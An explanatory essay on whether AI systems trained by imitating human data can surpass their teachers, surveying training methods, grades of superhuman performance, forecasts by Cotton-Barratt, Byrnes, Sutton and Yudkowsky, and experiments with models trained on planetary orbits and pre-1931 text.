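# Learning from other agents when the learner surpasses its teachers

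## Learners, teachers and what it means to surpass them

A learner surpasses its teachers when it becomes better at a task than the people, group or model it learned the task from. Students can surpass their professors, and new generations of scientists correct the textbooks they learned from. It seems puzzling that AI systems could do the same, because developers build language models largely by imitation, training them to reproduce what their teachers do or say in the same situation.

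*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) studied how a model can surpass its teachers at chess. It trained models to continue written records of games between people on the website Lichess, one character at a time. The training data included no boards, lists of rules or player ratings. The penalty for each prediction is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to what the human player actually did. Suppose 60% of players in some position make a losing move and 40% find the winning one. A model that predicts exactly 60% and 40% has an average penalty of 0.67, while a model that puts 99% on the winning move has an average penalty of 2.77. Training therefore pushes the model to blunder as often as the players do, and a perfectly trained model would seem to be exactly as good as the people it copied.

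In *DeepSeek-R1*, the Chinese company DeepSeek (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) similarly argued that in mathematics and programming, copying human worked solutions limits a model to the level of the examples and keeps it from finding better methods that no person would use. Whether that is right depends on what else a learner can get from its teachers, and on what "better" means when it has millions of them.

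### How the training works

Next-token prediction is imitation applied to writing. The model is trained only to predict which token, a word or a piece of one, comes next in text that people wrote. Developers call a model with only this training a base model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model continues with George W. Bush, then mentions the governor of Florida, and drifts into government deadlines and facts about the calendar, much as a scraped web page might.

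Developers next train the model to answer questions by giving it the same prediction task on a smaller set of questions with good answers. The economist Tom Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, counts this as imitation too. The model now imitates a group of paid contractors instead of the people who wrote the text on the web, and he suspects that it may lose some specialist knowledge as a result.

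Reinforcement learning needs no demonstration. The learner tries something, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned mathematics this way. It produced 16 answers to each question, and a program checked the final result of each. Each answer's weight in training was its score minus the average of the 16 scores, divided by their standard deviation. Leaving aside a bonus for correct formatting, if 4 of the 16 are right, each right answer gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and the model shifts towards whatever reasoning produced the right ones. If all 16 are right, or all 16 wrong, the scores don't differ, so the model learns nothing from that question. Lambert reports that many teams therefore keep only the problems that their starting model solves between 20 and 80% of the time.

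The score here is a verifiable reward, one that a program can check. One of Lambert's examples asks for the sum of the primes below 20, and the program looks for 77. Another asks for a short piece of code for Fibonacci numbers, which passes if it returns the right values for a few test inputs. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, introduced the term. The team had considered calling the rewards "ground truth", but code can be right in many ways without matching a reference answer.

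In distillation, the teacher is a model, usually one more capable than the learner. DeepSeek trained several smaller models on R1's outputs, and they reasoned better than the ordinary versions of the same models. Models have increasingly replaced people as teachers. According to Lambert, strong models now write better training answers to everyday questions than most human writers can at scale. Human work matters most on the hardest problems and in establishing which answers are correct.

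Biologists and psychologists use a wider term, social learning, for learning by observing or being taught by others instead of by one's own trial and error. In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024) built a puzzle box in which a bee must push a blue tab aside before it can push a red one and reach sugar. They left closed boxes with three colonies for three hours a day over 12 or 24 days, and no bee opened one. When they let untrained bees forage alongside a trained demonstrator, 5 of 15 learned to open the box. The experimenters could teach the demonstrators to push the blue tab only by temporarily hiding a reward beneath it. Learners can also surpass their demonstrators. In an earlier ball-rolling experiment that Bridges and colleagues cite, bees improved on the behaviour they had watched.

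Whether a language model learns socially depends on the definition. *Predator or provider?*, a paper on how wild animals respond to people, defines social learning to include learning from another individual's products, which would include books and web pages. *Learning from others is good, with others is better* gives reading a history book as an example of learning alone. The wider definition suits language models better, since nearly all they start from is things people have produced.

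### What a teacher can supply

A teacher can hand over several different things, and a learner's need for them does not end at the same point.

The most familiar form of teaching is a demonstration, such as a chess move, a written proof, or a bee pushing a blue tab. A demonstration is as good as the teacher's performance and includes the teacher's mistakes.

Teachers can also judge work that they did not produce and perhaps could not. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The language model's target is now how people rate answers rather than how they write them. The two can differ widely, since someone who can't cook a good soup may still be able to recognise one. Cunningham cites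 an experiment in which people preferred summaries from a model trained on such ratings to human-written ones 70% of the time. He cautions that it is unclear whether the human writers were aiming at the standard that the raters applied.

A learner that surpasses its teachers may also need other agents for facts it has not observed. A brilliant detective still has to ask the neighbour when the light went out, and the neighbour can help without being clever, just by having been at the window. *Knowledge-Creating LLMs* (Cunningham, 2026) splits a factual question into finding the relevant documented facts and inferring the answer from them. Once the learner has all the documented facts, it reaches a limit that rises only when somebody collects more.

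Finally, a teacher can pass on records of events without understanding them. An astronomer's logbook records where Venus appeared on a given night, and that position doesn't depend on what the astronomer believed about planets. Cunningham illustrates this with two prompts. The first is a question about where Venus will be on 16 June. The second is a log entry for an observation of Venus on 16 June, with the position left blank. A good predictor of human text should answer the question with what people believe and complete the log entry with what they would see. If the old logs contained a cycle that no astronomer had noticed, a model might use it to complete the log entry while still giving the conventional answer to the question. This case is hypothetical, and in 2023 he knew of no clear real example.

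Ordinary text mixes all of these. A single scientific paper demonstrates a method, evaluates earlier work, reports facts that its readers could not have known, and includes a table of measurements. The description "trained on human data" therefore does not specify how much of what the model absorbed was limited by human skill.

### Four grades of surpassing

When a learner has many teachers, "better than its teachers" can mean several things. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* that a language model imitates a group rather than any one person in it. A chatbot can discuss cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky with equal competence. That range would be remarkable in a person, but for everything the chatbot says, there may be a specialist who could have said it better.

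Cunningham distinguishes four grades of superhuman performance, each of which compares the model's average squared error with a different human benchmark. An invented example shows how a model can reach one grade without reaching another. In it, Ada, Ben and Chloe guess the heights of four towers in metres.

| | Tower 1 | Tower 2 | Tower 3 | Tower 4 | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
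| True height | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | |
| Ada | 40 | 66 | 82 | 98 | 11 |
| Ben | 46 | 60 | 84 | 96 | 17 |
| Chloe | 37 | 57 | 83 | 97 | 9 |
| Average of the three guesses | 41 | 61 | 83 | 97 | 5 |
| Closest guess on each tower | 40 | 60 | 82 | 98 | 2 |

Here a is the true answer, âᵢ is person i's answer, n is the number of people and E is the average over questions. The model reaches a grade only if its average squared error is no larger than the yardstick.

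| Grade | Human yardstick | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | The average person's error | (1/n) Σᵢ E[(a − âᵢ)²] | 12.3 |
| Medium | The error of the averaged answer | E[(a − (1/n) Σᵢ âᵢ)²] | 5 |
| Strong | The error of the best single person | minᵢ E[(a − âᵢ)²] | 9 |
| Super-strong | The error of the best person on each question separately | E[minᵢ (a − âᵢ)²] | 2 |

Chloe is the best single guesser, although she doesn't have the closest guess on any tower. Averaging works well on towers 1 and 2, where the errors fall on both sides of the truth and mostly cancel. On towers 3 and 4, all three people err in the same direction, so the average does too.

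Either the medium or the strong grade can be the harder one to reach. Here the averaged answer is harder to beat than Chloe's. But if Ben had guessed 30 metres too high every time, the averaged answer would have an error of about 102, while Chloe's would still be 9, so hers would be harder to beat. People face a similar choice when they decide whom to learn from. *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* counts at least 26 social learning strategies in earlier research, including "copy the majority" and "copy successful others".

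A model with an error of 4 would beat the average person, the averaged answer and Chloe, but it would lose to somebody who always knew which of the three to ask. Zhang and colleagues call it transcendence when a model that imitates several experts scores higher than the best of them, which corresponds to the strong grade. The super-strong grade requires much more, and it is the more relevant one for predicting what happens to a civilisation's knowledge. In his later essay, Cunningham plots three people with different specialities and traces the lowest cost that any of them achieves on each task. A model that only pools their knowledge can match that line, but to get below it, the model has to create knowledge that none of them had. He expects this mainly from models trained against the real world and much less from models trained on human judgement. How high a grade a model can reach by imitation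 alone is a separate question, for which he offers five mechanisms.

All four formulas contain *a*, the true answer, which somebody has to know independently of the teachers. This is a practical problem as well as a philosophical one. Cunningham notes that many tests of AI treat human labels as the truth, so a model that spots a dog the labellers missed is marked wrong. A tester can avoid this by using newly taken photographs of known dogs. There is no such workaround for the meaning of an ordinary sentence, because the sentence means what people take it to mean. A model may interpret sentences more consistently than a typical reader, but it is hard to see how it could be super-strong at this.

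### The question for forecasts

*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, describes today's methods for improving training data as drawing on a reservoir of human skill. This includes high-quality internet text, demonstrations that companies buy from experts, and practice tasks in which a model must rebuild software that people wrote. None of these sources provides skill above human level, so to go further, AI systems would have to produce better data than any that exists.

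If AI gained much of its ability from human data, running out of things to learn from that data could affect how fast it improves after it surpasses the people who produced the data. Whether it can keep improving is a separate question. A system could pass every human expert and then improve more slowly, at the same rate, or faster once it had other sources to learn from. Some forecasters expect a slowdown near human level, some expect no special effect at that level, and others expect a delay that does not stop progress from accelerating.

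## The case that progress slows near human level

The main arguments for a slowdown near human level start from the idea that AI has improved quickly because it could learn abilities that people had already developed. Going further would need other methods, which may be slower. None of these arguments implies that AI will stop at human level. Proponents disagree about what the other methods are and whether today's language models can use them.

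### Emulating human writing

In a 2023 essay on the future of language models, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt made the case that progress slows near human level. Between 2019 and 2023, OpenAI had released GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4, each far more capable than the one before. A common argument for expecting this trend to continue is that human ability is not a special point on any scale, so a system that is improving quickly as it approaches human level should keep improving quickly afterwards.

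Cotton-Barratt thinks applying this to base models is a mistake in principle. They can explain physics or write poetry because they emulate people who can, so he expects their progress to slow once their output is roughly as good as the best human work. The same reasoning covers knowledge of the law and skill at giving strategic advice, which also come from the text. He makes an exception for abilities that belong to the training process, such as how well it picks up a language or generalises from a pattern. These don't come from anybody's writing, so they could pass human level without slowing.

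Cotton-Barratt describes two idealisations that base models approach. One is the true distribution of human writing, which covers everything people might write in this world and in many slightly different versions of it, including some set a little in the future. The other is the best model anyone could train on the text that exists, with a large but not astronomical network and finite computing power. This model only approximates the true distribution, and actual models only approximate this model, because they train on less text and predict it less well. He compares them to a drunk version of the best trainable model. Stronger models are less drunk, so on this picture the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was a sobering up, which has a natural end.

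A perfect predictor of human writing can differ a lot from the best trainable model. Suppose a text asks for the remainder when you divide a 352-digit number by a 219-digit one. The perfect predictor would probably give the right answer, since a person who wrote down an answer would usually have worked it out. The best trainable model would almost always get it wrong if it had to answer at once, because it can do only a limited amount of computation before each token.

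A perfect predictor might also know more than humanity does. To predict what scientists will write next, it would need to judge which untested theories are plausible. Cotton-Barratt doubts that this would extend to radically new science, because a text describing such science is more likely to be fiction or a mistake. Still, he accepts that the limit of next-token prediction may lie above human level. When a reader objected that the limit is superintelligence, he replied that his claim was about the trend. He argues that scaling up base models stops working so well somewhere near human level, and that developers then have to use other methods, which "probably move a bit slower".

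Cotton-Barratt discusses two such methods. Scaffolding is a structure around a model that prompts it, passes its answers to other software and feeds the results back. It can give a model time to reflect, and if the model's quick answers are about as good as a person's, its considered ones might be better. Scaffolding alone, though, might only match what a group of people could do by working slowly and carefully. Fine-tuning means training a base model further to do well on some measure. Where success is easy to measure, as in chess or programming, he expected fine-tuning to take models past human level relatively early. He did not expect it to produce a superhuman company founder soon, because there would be too little data.

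Developers could also combine the two methods by having a model reflect at length, training a new model on the improved answers, and then repeating the process. Cotton-Barratt estimated that having GPT-4 write as much text as it had been trained on would cost about $10 billion at 2023 prices. After allowing for cheaper production, a smaller set of text and much longer reflection, he guessed that each round would cost between $100 million and $100 billion. A round might equal years or decades of human progress in how to think. He called this the "slow, boring" path to superintelligence, although he thought it could eventually produce centuries of such progress in a year. He therefore predicted a delay of several years before anything more extreme, during which AI would already be changing the world. He thought the nearly full automation of research was most likely 5 to 15 years away.

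### Copying and discovering

A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum about AI and reasoning, predicted a soft cap on AI at roughly human ability, beyond which progress remains possible but becomes much harder. The argument does not depend on how language models work. People find it much easier to acquire abilities that others already have than to develop new ones. For example, many twelve-year-olds can learn calculus, but hardly any could have invented it. The commenter expects the same of AI.

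On this view, human language is valuable as training data because people have already observed the world in many ways and compressed what they found into words. If any other record of reality were as useful, developers could train models on random video, audio and radio signals. Instead they go to great lengths to obtain human text. But language captures only part of reality. To learn the rest, an AI has to sample the world itself, and it learns much less that way from the same amount of data.

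One objection is that a developer could run a thousand copies of an AI that imitates a brilliant researcher. The commenter agrees that this will probably happen eventually and that AI will then far exceed human ability. But a thousand copies cost much more than one, they have to keep running for the discoveries to continue, and progress may be limited by a shortage of experimental data rather than of researchers.

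The weakest step in this argument is the inference that progress will slow because discovering ideas is harder than learning them from others. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI learns ten ideas a day from books and that discovering an idea takes a thousand times as much work. A single copy would then make one discovery every 100 days, which is a drastic slowdown. A thousand copies would make ten a day, provided that they didn't duplicate each other's work or have to wait for experiments. The soft cap therefore depends on how much more work it takes to discover an idea than to learn it, and on how much of that work extra computing power can do. The example of calculus shows that discovery is harder, but not how much harder it is for an AI.

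### Learning that changes the learner

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, took a related position in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023). He expected large language models (LLMs) to plateau before they could transform the world. In June 2026 he added a note saying he basically stood by the post but regretted the word "plateau". Each new version of the chess engine Stockfish easily beats the last, he pointed out, yet no chess engine will take over the world. On a test of half chess puzzles and half sports trivia, chess engines would stay at 50% however strong they became. He now says that LLMs may or may not keep getting better at some things, but will always be bad at certain others that are essential for transformative AI.

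Byrnes has chosen not to publish his full case, partly because he worries that it might help someone build dangerous AI. He published one part in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026). He uses "continual learning" to mean the kind of change a person undergoes over 20 years in a new career, as they acquire new ways of understanding the world and later ones build on earlier ones. In an artificial network, this kind of learning changes the weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what the network does. Developers normally freeze an LLM's weights when training ends, so it can then take in new information only through its context window, the text it can consider at one time.

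To argue that imitation can't produce continual learning, Byrnes imagines an LLM-style network that watches another program learn an Atari video game. The program starts with random moves and improves over a million rounds by changing its own weights. The network learns to predict each move, and then its developers freeze its weights. An ideal predictor with unlimited computing power could consider every possible program, find the one that was learning the game, and run it. A real network can only use the fixed weights that come closest, and those would have to reproduce the effects of a million rounds of weight changes. Byrnes thinks this is impossible in practice, because the only way to find out what a large learning algorithm will know after millions of steps is to run it, and a developer who does that is no longer using imitation.

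He makes the same point about people. An LLM may be good at imitating Joe as he is today and as he would be after a month of studying a branch of mathematics, since plenty of text comes from people who know that branch. But it can't imitate the month of learning, at least not in a way that would extend to a field nobody has written about. He accepts that a frozen model can mimic a few steps of learning from the text in its context window, so future LLMs might match what a sealed building full of geniuses could do in a minute. But he thinks that after a hundred years the geniuses would have created entirely new sciences and the LLMs would not.

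Byrnes also makes a testable prediction about an LLM trained on data with every trace of linear algebra removed, then given linear algebra textbooks in its context window. He strongly expects it to fail at tricky questions that the books don't answer directly. The concepts in linear algebra build on each other, so a reader has to understand matrices before eigenvectors. An LLM has only a fixed number of layers to work through such a sequence before it produces each token.

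A reader replied that the model could write explanations for itself. Its first layers could then use what its last layers had worked out when producing the next token, and reinforcement learning could teach it to write notes it can use easily. Byrnes answered that the notes only lengthen the textbook, which the model still has to understand from scratch each time, whereas a student's brain has changed by the time she rereads her notes. The reader also doubted that AI research requires learning anything as unfamiliar as linear algebra would be to such a model, since the relevant fields are already well developed. If that is right, LLMs could automate much of AI research even if Byrnes is correct about how they learn.

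Others expect the gap to close soon. Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. A method that updates the weights would be consistent with Byrnes's argument about imitation, although he doubts that LLMs could develop useful new concepts and train them into their own weights without outside help.

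Byrnes does not expect AI in general to stall. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), he argues that human intelligence rests on a learning algorithm more powerful than LLMs, that somebody will eventually reverse-engineer or reinvent that algorithm, and that superintelligence will follow. In June 2026 he guessed that this was probably 5 to 25 years away, though he would not rule out an earlier or later date. He expects LLMs to help researchers with this work the way ordinary programming tools do.

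### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led the work on DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, also believe that human data limits AI, but they expect agents that learn from their own experience to go far beyond it. Their 2025 paper, "Welcome to the Era of Experience", sets out this view. Sutton returned to it in a July 2026 speech, reported in Jin (2026), *强化学习之父：静态数据模式已达天花板，下一代AI路线靠经验*. He said that developers had used up many of the high-quality sources of human data, and that transferring knowledge from people to machines could not generate new knowledge. A model trained to act like a person has no goal, so it has no basis for judging whether its actions were good or its statements true.

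An agent that learns from experience produces its own data, which improves as the agent does. For example, a Go program that plays against itself produces beginner-level games at first and champion-level games later, and the quality of recorded human games doesn't limit how good its games can become. Sutton cites AlphaGo and AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for proving mathematical theorems, as evidence that this works.

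Go and formal mathematics are unusually favourable cases, because a computer can apply the rules perfectly and score the result. Rich Sutton argues that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent must keep correcting its approximations. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton and Javed, his former student, call synthetic data "a big mistake", partly for this reason. If Sutton is right about the complexity of the world, success at Go is only weak evidence that agents will learn as well outside a simulator.

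Both men now run companies based on these ideas. Silver's Ineffable Intelligence is valued at $5 billion and aims to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, calls it an "anti-LLM" developer of "superlearners". Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab in July 2026 to build an agent that never stops learning and runs on about 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses. When he announced the lab, Sutton called current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*).

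Sutton's proposed design, OaK, would have an agent set its own smaller problems and learn a skill for solving each one, much as a baby works out how to grasp a toy. The agent would then plan with these skills instead of individual movements. According to Hu (2026), in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*, Sutton admits that nobody can build OaK yet and that human-level AI may take another 5, 10 or even 20 years. He gives people a 10% chance of understanding intelligence deeply by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2040, as Jin (2026) reported in *“经验时代”的ChatGPT时刻何时到来？*. He is optimistic about how far this approach can go but does not expect it to get there quickly.

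### How the predictions have fared

Cotton-Barratt was right that developers would turn to methods other than scaling up base models. DeepSeek, for example, used reinforcement learning to teach R1-Zero mathematics, although researchers dispute how much new skill such training adds. His guess that the new methods would be slower looks doubtful in mathematics. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem about 80 years old. In August, however, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026) said that AI models were "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". It also noted that OpenAI had published ten new mathematical results from its latest model that month.

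These results rule out a hard ceiling at human level, but none of these forecasters predicted one. They also come from a field where a program can check the answer, which is where Cotton-Barratt expected fine-tuning to work early. They challenge the soft-cap argument more, because its own example, calculus, is a mathematical discovery. Its claim that AI must slow down when it has to gather data from the real world applies more to biology or engineering, where an experiment can take months.

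If any achievement that involves reinforcement learning counts as an exception, no result can refute the argument about base models, but the argument also has little bearing on the systems that companies build. A reader made a similar complaint to Byrnes in June 2026, pointing out that everyone expects future systems to combine a base model with a great deal of practice on varied tasks. Byrnes replied that he includes such training in what he means by an LLM and still expects it to fall short, which makes his position easier to refute than Cotton-Barratt's.

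Byrnes had supported his view earlier in 2026 by saying that mathematicians seemed to agree that LLMs had not come up with useful new conceptual frameworks. The unit distance result is some evidence against this claim, but it is not conclusive, because a mathematical result can combine existing concepts in a new way, and because Byrnes's prediction is about building whole new fields.

Sutton's statement that current AI systems can't discover knowledge independently is harder to defend, because he made it two months after the unit distance result. He could credit such results to reinforcement learning and count them as evidence for learning from experience. He moved some way toward this position in an interview two days after his speech, when he said that the industry's focus on human data over the past eight years had disappointed him but that the arrival of AI agents was a turning point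 (Jin, 2026, *对话强化学习之父萨顿*). If today's agents already learn from experience in the way that matters, though, it is less clear why the field needs the "fundamentally new ideas" that he called for when he founded Oak Lab.

The linear algebra experiment that Byrnes proposed would test his version more directly than these results do. He said at the time that nobody had run it.

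## The case that imitation sets no human limit

The main reply to the idea that a model trained by imitation can't surpass humans is that people often write down things they don't understand and could not have predicted. A ship's log contains the weather, and a newspaper contains yesterday's share prices. To predict such text well, a model has to learn about weather and markets as well as about sailors and journalists, and it could in principle become better than any person at forecasting the weather and share prices.

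### Predicting Brahe's next entry

*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes this argument with the example of Tycho Brahe. Brahe, a Danish astronomer, spent decades in the late 1500s recording the planets' positions. He never worked out the laws governing their motion, but Johannes Kepler later used his records to discover that planets move in ellipses, which helped lead Isaac Newton to his theory of gravity.

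A model trained only on text written up to 1601 would have to predict each position of Mars that Brahe recorded in his journal. Mars usually drifts eastward against the stars, but about every 26 months it seems to move backwards for a couple of months, because the Earth is overtaking it. To get the entries from those months right, the model would have to capture the motion of the two planets, not just Brahe's style of writing. Training would therefore strengthen whatever inside the model produces the better predictions, even though Brahe couldn't have made them himself.

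The size of this reward also matters. Suppose a model can narrow Mars's next position down to 16 equally likely values. Its penalty for that entry is −log(1/16), or 2.77. If it learns enough about orbits to get down to two values, the penalty falls to 0.69. But if the training data contain 10,000 such entries among a trillion tokens, the average penalty falls by only about 0.00000002. Training rewards the model for understanding planets, but it also rewards countless other improvements, many of which are easier to find.

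The supplement's argument is only about what is possible, and it describes modern language models as "not quite there yet". A later note adds that AI systems have since begun to do new mathematical work. The supplement also cites AlphaGo, which learned from human games of Go and later beat the best human players. But AlphaGo also practised against itself, so its success doesn't show what prediction alone can achieve.

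### Predictors and imitators

Yudkowsky (2023) argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the primes, such as "8,633, 89, 97". The writer could start with the primes and multiply them, but a model reading from left to right sees the product first and has to factor it to predict what follows. Yudkowsky doesn't expect GPT models to manage this with large primes, but the example shows that the writer's ability doesn't limit how hard the prediction can be.

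Similarly, a model that predicts the results section of a scientific paper has to forecast the outcome of an experiment, while the researchers only had to run it and write down what happened. The internet also contains games between chess engines, and a model would have to play better than any person to predict the engines' moves reliably.

Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to human error. Someone who can predict exactly which mistakes you will make isn't necessarily prone to them, just as an actress can play you convincingly without sharing your faults. Writers may also spend days on a passage that a language model must predict with a small, fixed amount of computation per token.

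Yudkowsky concluded that GPT models are trained on a harder task than being human. Several readers objected that being human has no obvious upper limit of difficulty either. According to a theory described in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, the brain also learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input, and no person does that perfectly. Yudkowsky replied that he was comparing the training task with how well people actually perform, and he accepted that the same could be said of nearly any task, including chess.

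This makes his claim easier to defend but less informative about any particular model. One critic imagined a game of rock paper scissors in which you see an encrypted version of your opponent's move before you choose your own. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, which may be harder than proving a famous theorem. Yet a program that wins a third of its games may just be guessing, so we can't judge how clever it is from the difficulty of perfect play.

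Researchers could test whether a model's ability comes mainly from predicting the world or from copying human thought by comparing two ways of having it predict how a news story will end. The model could predict the ending directly, or it could first write out the reasoning of a person trying to work it out. If the second method gives better answers, the model is getting much of its ability from steps of reasoning that people have already developed.

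*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) introduced BrainBench, a test that pairs the summary of a recent neuroscience paper with a copy whose findings have been changed. Human experts pick the version they think is real, and a model's choice is the version whose text it predicts better. The models did better than the experts, and a model with extra training on neuroscience papers did better still. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reported that models trained on scientific text in reverse did about as well on the test as models trained on normal text, which suggests that they don't succeed by following a neuroscientist's train of thought. However, choosing between two summaries is much easier than forecasting a result from scratch. The models may also have outperformed the experts by combining findings from thousands of papers, without learning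 anything about the brain that was new to science.

### Knowing more and giving the same answer

A model that had learned more than the people who wrote its training text might still answer questions as they would. Cunningham illustrates this with two prompts about Venus, an astronomer's log entry and a question. Suppose the model has found a cycle that puts Venus at position A on 16 June, but 95% of people who answer such questions say B. Predicting A lowers the model's penalty on the log entry but raises it on the question, so training pushes the model towards answering the question with B, even though it has learned enough to give a better answer.

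Cunningham thinks a model might find such a cycle because it has different priors, the assumptions a learner brings to the data. A person who assumes each unknown value resembles the nearest known one will miss a cycle that a learner with other assumptions would notice. Research since the 1950s has found that simple statistical models could beat experts at clinical judgements based on a few cues.

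He suggests having the model predict many observations, which people could then search for a pattern that reveals the hidden knowledge. This works only if there is a kind of text in which the truth is the most likely continuation. Astronomers keep logs of where Venus appeared, but nobody keeps a comparable log of which economic policy would have worked best. On questions like that, the only text available may be people's opinions. Developers can train a model to give correct answers instead of likely ones, but then they need a way to tell which answers are correct, and the training is no longer pure imitation.

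### A wiser person who doesn't exist

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, proposed another way to get better answers than people give. If a model is capable enough, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in a March 2023 interview, you can ask it what a person with great insight, wisdom and ability would do. Such a person may not exist, he said, but the model could probably work out how they would behave. He was responding to Patel's suggestion that next-token prediction could at most match human performance.

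When Patel asked where the model would get this insight, Sutskever said it would come from data about ordinary people. To predict people well, a model has to learn how their thoughts, feelings and ideas lead to what they write. It could then combine characteristics in a way, or to a degree, not found in any real person. He thought this would work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

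A chess model trained on games by beginners, club players and masters could learn that stronger players blunder less, and extend the trend to a player who never blunders. It could also learn that stronger players see further ahead. The main difficulty is that it couldn't work out from this trend alone what an even stronger player would see, and would have to do the extra calculation itself.

Training also supports this argument less than it supports the Brahe example. Brahe's journal contains the actual position of Mars, so training corrects the model when it gets that position wrong. No text contains what Sutskever's imaginary person would write, so nothing corrects the model's guesses. When real text claims to quote the wisest person who ever lived, the words usually come from a novelist or an admirer. Sutskever's argument therefore depends on how well models generalise beyond their data.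 In a later interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (November 2025), he called their generalisation "inadequate" and said this might help explain why they do better on tests than in practical use.

### Models trained on orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment much like the Brahe example in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets that obeyed Newton's laws, and recorded the planets' positions either every week or every six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a token. They then trained a transformer, the type of network used in most language models, to predict the next position. The transformer had 109 million parameters and was trained on 20 billion tokens. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the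 planets' positions in solar systems it had never seen.

The team tested whether the network had learned Newton's law of gravity or only something that worked for orbits. The law gives the force between a planet and its star as F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The team trained the network a little further, this time to predict the force. If it had already learned the law, a few examples should have been enough. But after it was trained on the true force at 1% of the points in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly.

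In a larger test with 10,000 solar systems, the team searched for the formula that best described the network's predictions in each of five samples. They found five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which leaves out distance. When they gave a simple program the true masses, positions and velocities and applied the same search to its predictions, they recovered the correct law all five times.

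These results support one part of the Brahe argument and count against another. The network learned to predict planets, which is all its training rewarded. But the supplement claims that such a model would have every reason to develop "scientific insights that Brahe never could", and what this network learned was of little use for a closely related question. The supplement itself cites research of this kind as a sign that current models fall short.

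Language models trained on text about physics also gave mostly poor answers. Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 450 positions from each of five solar systems, along with the force at ten of them, and asked for the force at the rest. The prompt didn't say that the values were forces, so the models had to infer that Newton's law applied. The test was small, and all three models are now more than a year old.

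Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to how the network was set up. When every bin is a separate token, the network has to learn from the data that neighbouring bins are close together in space, and Vafa and colleagues' network had learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead, and added noise during training to make the network robust to its own small errors.

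Their network predicted orbits well, but whether it resembled Kepler or Newton depended on how many earlier positions it was given. The team tested how accurately they could read the shape of the ellipse and the force from the network's internal activity, on a scale where 1 is perfect. With 100 earlier positions, the ellipse scored about 0.998 and the force about 0.9. With only the last two, the force scored about 0.999 and the ellipse about 0.9.

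Two positions can be enough because, over a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give

r₃ ≈ 2r₂ − r₁ + a(Δt)²

where r₁, r₂ and r₃ are successive positions and a is the acceleration due to gravity at r₂. The network can get the first two terms directly from its input, so what remains for it to learn is the effect of gravity.

However, the network given 100 positions made the better predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training for accurate prediction therefore didn't favor Newton's account over Kepler's. Liu and colleagues got the Newtonian version by imposing a restriction they chose because they already knew the law. They also gave every star the same mass, whereas the masses in Vafa and colleagues' data varied tenfold, and nobody could work out a star's mass from two positions of a planet. Finding the force in a network's internal activity also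 doesn't show that the network could use it for a new task, which is what Vafa and colleagues had tested.

### Models trained on old books

Researchers can also test the argument with real historical text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained a model with 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). They measured the model's surprisal, or how improbable a text is under the model, on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. Surprisal rose for events after 1930, particularly those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

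They also gave models of this kind a few example Python programs and asked them to write new ones. This resembles the linear algebra experiment that Byrnes proposed, though with examples in place of textbooks. Even with 100 attempts at each problem, the models did far worse than models trained on the web. Their only correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to the examples. One model turned a program for encoding a message into one for decoding it by changing a plus sign to a minus. Larger models did better, but the improvement was slow. These results fit Byrnes's prediction so far, although the models are small by current standards.

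Levine and colleagues repeat the question, posed by Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis, of whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. A convincing test would need cleaner data than they had. Some later text had leaked into their model's training data, so it had information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. If text about relativity leaked in the same way, the model's output could easily be mistaken for a discovery.

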